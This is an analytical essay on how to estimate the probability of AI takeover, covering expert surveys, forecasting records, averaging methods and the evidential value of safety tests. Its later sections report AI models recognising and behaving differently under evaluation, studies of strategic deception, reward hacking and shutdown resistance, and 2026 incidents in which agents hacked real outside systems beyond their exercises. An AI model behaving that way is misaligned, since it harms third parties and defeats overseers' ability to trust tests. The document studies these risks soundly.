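AI Impacts' much larger survey suggests that familiarity has only a modest effect. Participants who had thought a lot about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave probabilities similar to or somewhat higher than those of other participants. Having thought about a subject isn't the same as knowing its technical terms, but if the arguments convinced nearly everyone who understood them, the difference would probably be larger.

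In the survey where Field found 77% agreement, 43% of the experts agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements. Holding both views is reasonable, because a person can think a 20% risk estimate is far too high and still want somebody to work on the problem.

### Asking the machines

Kauk put AI Impacts' general question, word for word, to 241 language models from 33 developers. Their answers varied much less than people's do. The median was 10%, and the middle 90% fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. Given a list of four possible causes, the models chose loss of control 88% of the time.

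These 241 answers should not be counted as additional expert opinions, because language models learn from text people wrote, very probably including the surveys described here. 18% of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. Developers' training choices also affect how models answer such questions. If AI takeover were impossible, the models would have learned from the same text and would presumably still answer about 10%, so their answers are little evidence either way (the likelihood ratio is close to 1). Kauk likewise thinks the answers are unlikely to be independent judgments, and warns that AI systems may give people the impression of a consensus that doesn't exist among humans.

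More expensive models, however, which are usually more capable, gave higher estimates, from 7.0% for a typical model at the cheapest end to 13.2% at the most expensive. The higher estimates may reflect information that more capable models have about their own abilities. But these models may also have absorbed more of what people have written about AI risk, or been trained differently in how to discuss it. Newer models didn't give higher estimates than older ones, but they agreed with one another more, as would be expected if their developers had trained them on increasingly similar text.

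Kauk suggests two tests. Developers could keep published estimates out of a model's training data and see whether it still answers 10%, and researchers could check whether models' answers rise with their measured abilities. Without such tests, a funder who has already accounted for the human surveys has no reason to change her estimate because a chatbot gives a similar one.

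## How much confidence a forecast can bear

Nobody has a track record of forecasting AI takeovers, because none has ever happened. But many people who have given a probability of takeover have also forecast ordinary events, such as an AI system's score on an exam, and some of those results are now known. How accurate those forecasts were might help a funder decide how far to trust the surveys on takeover.

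### What the results show so far

The largest check concerns the 2022 tournament, in which superforecasters gave a much lower probability of extinction from AI than the experts did. By mid-2025, the answers were known for 38 of its 172 questions, which covered subjects including AI, nuclear weapons, bioweapons and climate technology. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters were about as accurate overall as experts forecasting in their own fields. Both groups did far better than educated members of the public, whose typical score would have ranked near the bottom of the tournament.

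The typical participant nevertheless failed to beat two simple formulas, one predicting that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. The formulas did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about things that change slowly. The median of many people's forecasts was considerably more accurate than the typical participant's, but still didn't clearly beat the formula that extended the trend.

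On AI, both groups expected much less progress than there was.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on competition maths problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

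Each of these results favours the experts' forecasts over the superforecasters' by a likelihood ratio of between 2 and 4. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65, but that assumes the results are independent, and a single surge in AI's abilities probably explains them all.

In climate technology the experts made the larger errors. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024; the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Experts may expect faster progress in their own field than outsiders do. That would have made their forecasts more accurate for AI, which advanced quickly, and less accurate for hydrogen, which didn't. If so, the AI experts' better results are weaker evidence of insight than they appear.

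Most people who made forecasts later, when AI was already improving quickly, still expected too little. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of progress with earlier forecasts, including those Todd made as a member of the Institute's expert panel. Superforecasters and the public were the least accurate, AI experts did better, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd thinks a forecaster would have done well to take what those leaders predicted for the next six months and expect it within six to 18 months.

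In August 2025 Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, by the end of 2026. Most of the panel's forecasts were lower, but AI had reached 94% by September 2026. Todd also gave AI a 7% chance of solving a problem like the Millennium Prize ones by the end of 2027. AI solved one that same September, though the median researcher in a December 2024 survey had expected this to take until about 2054.

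Todd had argued since early 2025 that human-level AI might arrive by 2030, so he had some reason to look for forecasts that were too slow. But most of his examples are easy to check, and he also reports forecasts that were right. He and most other forecasters expected AI to have little effect on employment or GDP by now, and it hasn't had much.

### From exam scores to takeover

Mistakes about how fast AI improves matter because faster progress would probably make AI more dangerous. By the figures from the Institute's expert panel, someone who goes from being sure of slow progress to being sure of rapid progress should multiply her estimate of the risk by five. But the estimates of the worried and sceptical forecasters in the Institute's adversarial collaboration differed by a factor of 167. If the panel is roughly right about the effect of speed, most of that gap must have another cause.

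The Forecasting Research Institute tested whether accuracy was linked to beliefs about long-term risk by dividing the tournament's participants into four groups, from least to most accurate, and comparing their estimates of risk by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero. Accuracy may still matter, since it was measured on only 38 questions, many of which had nothing to do with AI. But a funder can't settle the dispute by following the most accurate forecasters.

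A forecaster can also be right about what AI systems will be able to do but wrong about how people will respond to them. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews predictions that Daniel Kokotajlo made in 2021 about the years up to 2026. Kokotajlo, who later led the team behind the scenario *AI 2027*, was largely right about the technology. For instance, he expected chatbots to develop into agents that act for their users, and he was close on the size of the largest training runs. He was mostly wrong about politics and culture, where he expected a great surge of AI propaganda, AI systems that changed people's political views, and an internet split into separate ideological networks.

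Nardo concludes that skill at forecasting technology may not extend to forecasting the political decisions that will increasingly shape what AI does. In the forecasts he got wrong, Kokotajlo also consistently overestimated how much AI would damage public life by 2026. This gives sceptics some support, since AI gained the predicted abilities roughly on time but much of the predicted harm did not occur. But this is one person's record, and chatbots' failure to change people's votes is weak evidence about whether much more capable systems could take power.

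*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, lists the shortage of forecasts with known results among the field's main weaknesses. It recommends that governments use forecasts to decide which situations to prepare for, rather than plan around a single number.

### Why waiting for the result doesn't help much

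Forecasters often measure accuracy with the Brier score, which is the square of the error. An event counts as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't:

score = (probability − outcome)²

Lower scores are better. Someone who gives rain a 70% chance scores 0.09 if it rains (an error of 0.3, squared) and 0.49 if it stays dry (an error of 0.7, squared). Over many days, people get the best average score by giving the probabilities they really believe.

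Suppose one person puts the chance of an AI takeover by 2100 at 1%, another puts it at 0.1%, and no takeover happens. The first scores 0.0001 and the second 0.000001, a difference of less than 0.0001. A weather forecaster would improve their score by more than that on a single rainy day by putting the chance of rain at 70.02% instead of 70%. Yet the difference between 1% and 0.1% could determine whether a large research programme is worthwhile.

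The gap is wider for someone who said 20%, because her score would be 0.04 if no takeover happens. But even if 20% was the right probability, she had an 80% chance of getting a worse score than the sceptic. We can't tell a bad forecast from bad luck using one outcome, and we can't rerun the century to get more.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) say in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary forecasting tournaments suit this subject badly, because results come slowly and it is hard to find nearer events to stand in for distant ones. Tetlock's early work on forecasting relied on exact questions with deadlines, but Harford calls setting a deadline and waiting "not wholly satisfactory" when the prediction is human extinction.

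Instead of waiting for the outcome, organisers can score people on how well they predict other people's forecasts, as the 2022 tournament did for its long-range questions. Suppose they ask two groups for the chance of extinction by 2100, and score each person on how closely she predicts the other group's median. If she expects the other group to study the evidence carefully, her best strategy may be to do the same. She gets her score within weeks. People who do well at this also tend to be accurate on short-range questions, but nobody knows whether they are also accurate over decades.

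The method's weakness is that it rewards agreement even when everyone is wrong. If a respected researcher has said 5%, forecasters can expect each other to stay near 5%, and they will all score well whether the true risk is 5% or 0.1%. The blogger titotal describes in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* how a community could settle on 5% in this way because one prominent person said it first.

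### Forecasting smaller disasters

Another substitute is to forecast disasters small enough to happen soon and leave people alive to record them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (September 2026) introduced the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a set of AI-generated forecasts of harms of many sizes from AI accidents, cyberattacks and epidemics. One threshold is 100,000 deaths or $220 billion of damage.

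The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) collects forecasts from four leading AI models every week. Each model searches the web, reads what it finds, and submits probabilities with a short explanation. The published figure is the median of the four. The table compares the forecasts of 10 September 2026 for events that kill at least a tenth of humanity with those the Institute's expert panel made earlier that year.

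| Forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe caused by AI, according to AIRO | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI, according to the experts | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Catastrophe from any cause, according to AIRO | 1.1% | 8.5% | 19% |
| Catastrophe from any cause, according to the experts | Not given | 4.2% | 10% |

The main argument for taking AIRO seriously is that AI systems have become very good at ordinary forecasting. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the best of them now equal or beat top human forecasters on the usual kinds of question. But they share a weakness with humans, as shown in the summer of 2026, when the best human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. It solved one a few months later.

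AI systems may also be worse at "if" questions. When the Institute tested this about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on these questions than on ordinary ones. Newer models may have improved, but nobody has yet shown by how much. AIRO includes several "if" questions. For example, the models' estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2030 is about 1.4 times higher if AI's general ability in March 2027 is well above their forecast.

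The four models aren't independent forecasters either. Two came from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, and the growing agreement between models that Kauk found could make an ensemble's forecast look more certain than it should. Even so, the four forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. Harford gave AIRO's figure for 2050 as under 5%, so the median may have dropped by more than a point within weeks. Whatever caused the difference, a funder shouldn't treat 6% as more precise than "a few per cent".

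AIRO's most useful forecasts are those of smaller harms, because people will be able to check them. If AI systems gave a 5% chance to each of a hundred unrelated harms and 30 of them happened, that would show the forecasts were too low. Working out the chance of a takeover from the number of smaller disasters is much harder. titotal tried something similar for terrorism, using records of more than 13,000 attacks. Extending the trend in those attacks to a death toll equal to the whole human population gave a 3-in-a-billion chance of extinction from terrorism in the next 50 years. titotal advises readers not to take that number seriously, since a slight bend in the trend line could make it a thousand times smaller.

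The same problem would arise with AI. Suppose that among accidents killing at least 1,000 people, each tenfold increase in deaths makes an accident ten times rarer. Then about one such accident in 8 million would kill everybody. If each tenfold increase makes an accident 30 times rarer, the figure is about one in 16 billion. We couldn't determine which is right from a few years of data on small accidents.

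A takeover might not fit such a trend. An AI system waiting for a good opportunity to seize power would cause no small disasters beforehand, and careless or badly designed systems might cause many without ever trying to take over. AIRO's thresholds also allow a harm to count because of financial losses alone. A software failure that cost businesses $220 billion and killed nobody would be serious, but we might learn little from it about the risk of takeover.

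### When the argument itself may be wrong

Someone can calculate a tiny probability correctly from false assumptions, and checking the arithmetic will not reveal the mistake. In 1954 American scientists tested a hydrogen bomb they expected to release about 6 megatons of energy. It released 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of the lithium in it would hardly react.

Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg explain in *Probing the Improbable* (2010) how to allow for such mistakes. An estimate of risk should include the chance that the argument behind it is unsound:

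risk = (chance the argument is sound × risk if it is) + (chance it is flawed × risk if it is)

Suppose an argument puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the argument is flawed, in which case the risk is 5%. The total risk is then 0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.05, or about 0.05%. That is about 500 times the original figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. Calculating the original figure to more decimal places would barely change the total.

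The next table applies the same correction to other estimates, again assuming a 5% risk if the argument is flawed.

| What the argument implies | Risk if the argument has a 1% chance of being flawed | Risk if it has a 10% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 0.05% | 0.5% |
| 0.12% | 0.17% | 0.6% |
| 10% | 9.95% | 9.5% |
| 99.99% | 99.0% | 90.5% |

The reader who put the chance of one person or AI agent gaining overwhelming power at less than one in 100,000 needs a very reliable argument. If the risk would be 5% without that argument, a 1-in-5,000 chance that it is flawed would double the estimate. The sceptical forecasters' 0.12% is easier to defend because, on the same assumption, it is consistent with a 2.4% chance that a reassuring argument is wrong. They may well have already allowed for that possibility, in which case adjusting their figure for it would count the same doubt twice.

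The 5% is the weak point in these calculations. titotal warns against false humility, where people who know little about a danger feel that any very low probability would be overconfident. titotal imagines a friend, Ed, who knows almost nothing about volcanoes and so gives the Yellowstone supervolcano a 5% chance of a giant eruption in the next 50 years. The real figure is about 1 in 14,000, so Ed's estimate is about 700 times too high.

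A flaw in an argument for safety is not evidence of danger. If the argument for one in a million turned out to be wrong, we would fall back on the probability we should have assigned without it, which might also be very low. With a fallback of 0.1% instead of 5%, the 1% chance of a flaw raises the total only to about 1 in 90,000. People who use this method against sceptics therefore have to justify their fallback figure. For AI, they can point out that a sizeable share of people who study it give 5% or more. That is a better reason than Ed had, though the surveys can't show that those people are right.

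Doubt about the argument weakens the case for near certainty at least as much. Even if Yudkowsky and Soares's argument made catastrophe certain when sound, and the risk were 5% when it wasn't, a person would have to be about 99% sure the argument was sound to give catastrophe a probability of 99%. Very few arguments about machines that nobody has built deserve so much trust. If the argument behind Roman Yampolskiy's 99.99% had a 10% chance of being wrong, and the risk in that case were again 5%, his forecast would fall to 90.5%. Humanity's chance of survival would rise from 1 in 10,000 to nearly 1 in 10.

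For a funder, the correction matters more when the original estimate is very low. Raising an estimate from one in a million to 0.05% makes the expected loss 500 times larger. Lowering one from 99.99% to 90.5% hardly weakens the case for research on preventing a takeover, and might strengthen it, since the research now looks more likely to succeed. The correction barely changes estimates near 10%.

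### Two ways to average

A funder who can't tell which forecasters are right may want to combine their forecasts, and her method can matter as much as the forecasts themselves. The ordinary average of the sceptics' 0.12% and the worried group's 20% is about 10%. The geometric mean of odds, another popular method, gives 1.7%. The odds against a catastrophe are about 832 to 1 for the sceptics and 4 to 1 for the worried group. Multiplying 832 by 4 and taking the square root gives odds of about 58 to 1, or 1.7%. In the earlier example with three grants, the funder would choose interpretability if she used the 10% figure and work on present harms if she used 1.7%.

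*Average probabilities, not log odds* favours the ordinary average over the geometric mean of odds for combining two experts' forecasts when you have no idea which expert to trust. If one says 10% and the other says 1%, the ordinary average is 5.5%, while the geometric mean of odds gives a probability of 3.2%. If exactly one expert is right, and each is equally likely to be right, the laws of probability require 5.5%.

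The geometric mean has advantages when every forecast is a slightly inaccurate reading of the same evidence. It has been more accurate than the ordinary average in some large tests on everyday questions. It is also more sensitive to the difference between a low estimate and an extremely low one. If the sceptics had said one in a million instead of 0.12%, the ordinary average would still be about 10%, but the geometric mean would fall from 1.7% to 0.05%. That sensitivity is a drawback if the extremely low estimate is careless, and a single estimate of 0% makes the result zero.

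### What Bates's 1.6% means

Bates's 1.6% estimate depends heavily on this choice. He asked 42 readers of three online forums, where concern about AI is common, to assume that somebody invents AGI and give probabilities for six steps much like Carlsmith's. Multiplying the average answers gave 18.7%. When he asked directly for the overall risk, the average was 23.2%.

Bates thought these averages hid the range of opinion on each step, so he had a computer pick one person's answer to each question at random, multiply the six answers, and repeat this 5,000 times. About 38% of the results were below 1%, just over half were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or higher. The geometric mean of the odds was 1.6%.

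Many of the results were low because a single low answer makes the product small, and no other answer can raise it. Four answers of 60% and one of 10% multiply to about 1.3%, and adding a sixth answer of 100% leaves that product unchanged.

Readers objected to picking the answers separately, because it assumes that a person's view of one step is unrelated to her view of the others. Suppose Ann gives every step 10% and Ben gives every step 99%. Ann's overall risk is one in a million and Ben's is 94%, so the average of the two is 47%. But if a computer picks one of their answers at random for each step, the average result is only 2.6%, because most of the mixtures contain several of Ann's low answers. If Ann is generally optimistic about AI and Ben generally pessimistic, most of those mixtures describe a view that neither of them holds.

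In reply to a reader, Bates worked out what would happen if he kept each person's answers together. The results are approximate because some people skipped questions.

| How the answers are combined | Ordinary average | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing different people's answers | 9.6% | 1.6% |
| Keeping each person's answers together | 17.3% | 2.3% |

Mixing the answers lowers the estimate by less than half, but the choice of average changes it by a factor of six or more. That choice therefore accounts for most of the gap between Bates's 1.6% and the higher figures.

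Another reader used a bet to show why the geometric mean can mislead someone who has to act. You win if two coins both land heads. One coin is fair. The other lands heads either 2% or 98% of the time, and you think those two rates are equally likely. Your chance of winning is either 1% or 49%. The ordinary average is 25%, while the geometric mean of the odds gives 9%. If a win pays $80 and a loss costs $20, you gain $5 per bet on average, but someone who relied on the 9% would refuse to bet.

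Bates answered, fairly, that the spread of results matters more than any average. But he describes the spread as the chance that we live in a world with low or high risk, when he measured disagreement among 42 volunteers. If they had all given the same mistaken answers, there would have been no spread, but the real uncertainty would have been just as large.

### Which average a funder should use

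A funder who goes by expected value should use the ordinary average. A grant's expected benefit is proportional to the probability of the danger, so being evenly split between 0.12% and 20% has the same effect on her decision as being sure of about 10%. Using the geometric mean would make her spend as if the higher estimate were much less likely to be right than she thinks.

But she doesn't have to weight the two groups equally. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 worried people because they disagreed, so the equal numbers don't show how expert opinion divides. If she thinks the worried group has a 10% chance of being right and the sceptics a 90% chance, her average is 2.1%. If she gives the worried group a 1% chance, her average is 0.3%, and more than half of that still comes from the worried group's estimate.

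She can't use track records to choose the weights, because accuracy on short-range questions had no clear link with beliefs about long-term risk. If she would accept any weight between a tenth and a half for the worried group, her estimate runs from about 2% to 10%. She can report that range honestly, but it depends more on whom she trusts than on anything either group has calculated.

An average also doesn't show which results the risk comes from. In Bates's simulation, more than half of the results were below 3%, but together they contributed less than 0.8 of the 9.6 percentage points in the ordinary average. The 5% of results at 50% or above contributed at least 2.5 points. Bates therefore wants funders to spend much more on finding out whether the risk is high or low. Self-described experts differed from the other respondents mainly on whether an AI system that had begun to seek power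 would go on to disempower nearly everyone. They put this at 76%, compared with 57% for the whole group, so evidence about people's ability to contain such a system might do more to settle the disagreement than another survey.

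## What tests of present AI systems can show

Testing existing systems could provide some of that evidence. Before a company releases an AI model, its staff and sometimes outside evaluators put the model in situations where it could lie, cheat or resist control, and record what it does. Bad behaviour is fairly easy to recognise, but good behaviour is harder to interpret because a system that secretly wanted power would also have a reason to behave well until it was strong enough to take it.

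### What a clean test is worth

Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that an AI system has hidden aims of this kind. In their test, a system with hidden aims would misbehave 10% of the time, since it would usually be careful, while a system without them would misbehave 1% of the time because of an ordinary fault.

In a group of 1,000 systems that matched her figures exactly, 100 would have hidden aims, and 10 of those would misbehave in the test. Of the 900 without hidden aims, 9 would misbehave. If her system misbehaves, the probability that it has hidden aims therefore rises from 10% to 10 in 19, or about 53%. If it behaves well, the probability falls only to 90 in 981, or about 9%.

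A bad result would change her mind much more, but she has only a 1.9% chance of seeing one. Weighting each result by its probability gives her expected credence after the test:

(0.019 × 52.6%) + (0.981 × 9.2%) = 10%

This is the credence she started with, as Bayes' rule requires, so neither she nor her critics can count both results as support.

The clean result is weak evidence mainly because the test rarely detects hidden aims in systems that have them. The next table shows results for different detection rates, with everything else the same.

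| How often the test catches a system with hidden aims | Credence after a clean test | Credence after a bad one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 10% |
| 10% | 9.2% | 53% |
| 50% | 5.3% | 85% |
| 90% | 1.1% | 91% |

Researchers can try to measure this rate by training a model to have a hidden aim and counting how often their tests find it. But an aim that someone planted may be easier to find than one that arose by accident.

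Many weak tests can also add up, but only if the system can't tell that they are tests.

### Systems that recognise tests

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best models can often tell when they are being tested. If a system with hidden aims recognised every test, it might misbehave during testing no more often than any other system. This is the case in the first row of the table, where neither test result changes the estimated probability.

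Anthropic uses tools that read a model's internal state to check whether the model thinks it is being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the company found Claude Mythos 5.2 treating the situation as a test in 43% of the test transcripts it examined, in a way that influenced a real choice. The figures for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%. cheema complains that Anthropic published little about how the model's behaviour changed. This matters because a model that recognises a test might be more careful than usual, or might take more risks because nobody seems likely to get hurt.

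*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that refused to give a verdict on one leading model because the model's output so often referred to being tested. The paper also describes a partial remedy, in which researchers led by Hua altered the activity inside a model so that it behaved more as it would in ordinary use. If a model still behaves well after such a change, the good result deserves more weight, because it is less likely to depend on the model recognising the test.

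### Grading the evidence

Hidden aims are only one of the things a takeover would require. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, examined the evidence for eight properties that appear in theories of how AI systems might seize power. They chose 19 studies from 2024 and 2025. Some studies covered more than one property, so there were 25 assessments in all. For each one, three of the authors separately judged three kinds of validity:

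- Construct validity is whether the test measures the property it claims to measure. A model that seems to deceive people may only be repeating a pattern from its training data.
- Content validity is whether the test covers the whole property. A model that can copy its own files may still be unable to pay for a computer to run them on.
- External validity is whether the result would hold in real use.

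They scored each kind as "reasonable", "caution" or "insufficient" by majority vote. A single "insufficient" made the study's result "speculative". Otherwise, at least two "reasonable" scores made it "highly plausible", or "highly implausible" if the study had found evidence against the property. All other results were "weakly plausible" or "weakly implausible". The verdict on each property depended on its strongest studies and whether they agreed.

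| Property | Meaning | Results for | Results against | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | Making and carrying out plans independently | 3 | 0 | Weakly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | Making and maintaining copies of itself | 1 | 1 | Speculative |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Pursuing a goal that suited training but is wrong elsewhere | 1 | 0 | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | Changing people's minds | 2 | 0 | Weakly plausible |
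| Reward hacking | Exploiting flaws in how its developers score it | 2 | 0 | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | Resisting shutdown | 2 | 0 | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness | Knowing and using facts about itself and its circumstances | 3 | 3 | Weakly implausible |
| Strategic deception | Creating false beliefs in order to achieve something | 6 | 1 | Weakly plausible |

Uuk and colleagues describe the evidence for loss of control as "weakly plausible". No study scored "reasonable" for external validity. One study of self-preservation, for example, put 16 models in a crisis where they could achieve their goal only by doing harm. The models that did harm may have been solving the problem they were given, without any particular tendency to preserve themselves.

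"Weakly plausible" is a grade for the evidence, and Uuk and colleagues stress that it is not a probability. A blurred photograph of a London garden is weak evidence whether it seems to show a fox or a wolf, but a viewer should probably believe only the fox, because foxes are common there. Similarly, someone who puts the chance of takeover at 0.1% and someone who puts it at 50% could both accept this grade. Uuk and colleagues do not combine the eight properties into an overall judgment, because nobody has a tested account of how they would work together.

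A drawback of the rule is that weak studies never add up to a strong verdict. Strategic deception has six results in its favour, four of them "weakly plausible", and gets the same verdict as goal misgeneralisation, which has one. If the studies were independent, and each of those four results were twice as likely if models deceive strategically as if they don't, the combined likelihood ratio would be 16. The studies probably aren't independent, since most of them pushed models towards deception in similar ways, but the evidence for deception is still better than the shared verdict suggests.

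The scores also depend on who gives them. All three raters agreed on 60% of the 75 scores. Their agreement was only 0.24 on one standard measure, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, but 0.67 on another that works better when most of the scores are the same. Stricter scoring would move five of the six "weakly plausible" properties to "speculative", while more generous scoring would move agency and strategic deception to "highly plausible".

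### The finding against situational awareness

Situational awareness is the only property that the evidence counted against models having. In the only study that met the standard for a strong verdict, Phuong and colleagues found that models failed tasks requiring it. The evidence that models have it was less convincing, because models that seem to recognise a test may have memorised its questions.

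This is also reassuring about other properties, because a system that doesn't understand its own situation can't easily behave well just for the examiners, which makes its good test results better evidence. But more generous scoring would change the verdict to "weakly plausible", and the verdict covers only systems available up to mid-2025. The 43% that Anthropic reported for Claude Mythos 5.2 is newer evidence that at least one part of situational awareness, recognising a test, now affects what models do.

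Uuk and colleagues warn that reviews like theirs may always lag behind the best systems. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, has the same problem with its own measurements. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities models need for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

The public depends partly on developers' reports for information about newer models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models are very unlikely to have severe hidden faults that affect their behaviour everywhere. The argument draws on tests of the finished models, the company's experience with earlier models and with training methods designed to go wrong, and details of how it trained the current models. One limitation Anthropic lists is that models may recognise they are being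 tested without the company detecting it.

Outside checks of such claims are still limited. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only Anthropic's own report to work from for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have blocked publication, though it removed nothing. METR had much more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Both reviews cover existing models, and later models could pose a high risk even if these pose a low one.

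### Can a test be realistic enough?

Better studies could fix some of these weaknesses, but perhaps not all. Uuk and colleagues think high external validity may be "structurally unachievable" for the most dangerous properties if researchers act responsibly. They are right about the extreme case, because the most realistic test of whether a system could spread across the internet and survive attempts to delete it would be to let it try, which nobody should do.

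However, their standard for a "reasonable" score is much lower. It requires several kinds of model, conditions close to real use, varied instructions and a check for whether models recognise the test. Many studies fell short for ordinary reasons, such as relying mostly on one family of models, and researchers could correct these problems without endangering anyone.

If no safe experiment could convincingly show that a system would seize power, none could convincingly rule it out either. Strong evidence of danger would then be missing whether or not the danger was real, so its absence should not change how worried people are.

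Some tests have produced realistic evidence by accident. In 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated computer network. The institute had left internet access on, and Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that in 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. In four other incidents, Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside companies' systems during exercises that the evaluators had told them were simulations. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious (*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). A Claude model did the second stage of that search, so the result depends partly on how well one Claude model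 can judge others.

These incidents are strong evidence that AI systems can exceed the limits people set for them, but much weaker evidence of hidden aims. The woman's test was informative because systems without hidden aims rarely misbehaved in it. A hacking exercise is less informative, because a system that is merely too eager to finish the task may also break the rules. If a system with hidden aims would break them in 30% of such runs and an overeager one in 20%, seeing it happen once would raise her credence that the system has hidden aims only from 10% to 14%. In *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, Moody (2026) objects to the word "rogue" for a similar reason. He thinks it makes the systems sound human and obscures the real problems.

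Newer models have behaved better than Mythos 5, but that result is also ambiguous. Anthropic and the AI Security Institute disagree about whether the newer models were better trained or better at recognising a test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

### What would change each side's mind

A surprising result is harder to reinterpret if people have said beforehand what it would mean. The Forecasting Research Institute asked the worried and sceptical groups to do this in April and May 2023, in the project that produced the estimates of 20% and 0.12%. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that the groups spent eight weeks reading, arguing and making forecasts. The typical sceptic put in 80 hours and the typical worried participant 31.

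The worried group and the sceptics hardly converged. The worried group's median estimate of the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, but three of them gave growing attention from politicians and the public as the reason. Misunderstanding probably wasn't the main obstacle to agreement, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

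The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their estimates. They and the organisers considered about 250 ideas and made forecasts on the most promising questions, nearly all of which will have an answer by 2030. The best question for bringing the two sides together was whether METR or a similar group would conclude that AI systems can plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down in the real world.

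Even this would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the calculation with two participants they call Blake, whose estimate was 0.2%, and Yael, whose estimate was 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 points. If METR reached that conclusion, Yael would go up to 30.5% and Blake would barely move, so the gap would widen. If it didn't, Yael would go down to 19.4% and the gap would narrow. Yael gave the conclusion a 31.5% chance and Blake gave it 15%. If its probability is 22%, which is between their forecasts, the gap would shrink by about one point on average.

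The expected gap doesn't shrink at all under Yael's own forecast, because her expected credence has to equal her present one. The narrowing comes entirely from giving some weight to Blake's forecast. If two people follow Bayes' rule and agree on how likely every test result is, they can never expect a test to reduce the difference between their average estimates, though the result could still surprise them.

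The table shows how the median participant in each group expected to revise their probability in response to some of the events they considered. The starting probabilities were about 25% for the worried group and 0.1% for the sceptics.

| Event by 2030 | Worried group's estimate if it happens | Sceptics' estimate if it happens | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds the three abilities | 25% | 1% | No such finding reported |
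| Superforecasters put the risk at 5% or more | 28% | 1% | Depends on a survey in 2030 |
| Three of five named safety researchers halve their estimates | 6% | 0.1% | No sign of it |
| Experts agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | 2% | 0.1% | No |
| AI causes a major disaster, then a larger one | 17% | 1.3% | None reported |
| AI swings an election without anyone directing it to | 20% | 1% | None reported |
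| A developer tries to disable an expensive system because it sought power | 30% | 0.2% | Arguably half met |
| Two major powers are at war for a year | 40% | 0.2% | No |
| AI solves one of a list of famous mathematical problems | 20% | 0.12% | Yes |

The worried group cared most about progress on alignment, while the sceptics cared most about lethal technology and real examples of AI systems seeking power. Both groups would also give a lot of weight to people they already trusted changing their minds. Christiano, Nanda and Soares, three of the five safety researchers, were still giving warnings in 2026.

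Of the forecast events, the mathematical one has most clearly happened, since OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem. The sceptics had given such a result a 20% chance and the worried group 10%, so this time the sceptics forecast AI's abilities better. But both groups had said that it would hardly change their estimates of the chance of catastrophe, so it would be inconsistent for them to treat it now as strong evidence for either side.

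The incidents of 2026 come closest to what the sceptics wanted to see. Besides the cases involving Claude, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) describes a hearing where the breach was a main subject. The project's list of power-seeking behaviour included hacking and manipulating people, if the system did so on its own initiative. The question also required a developer to try to disable the system because of what it did, and there is no report that one has. Even if this had happened, the median sceptic expected to raise their estimate only to 0.2%.

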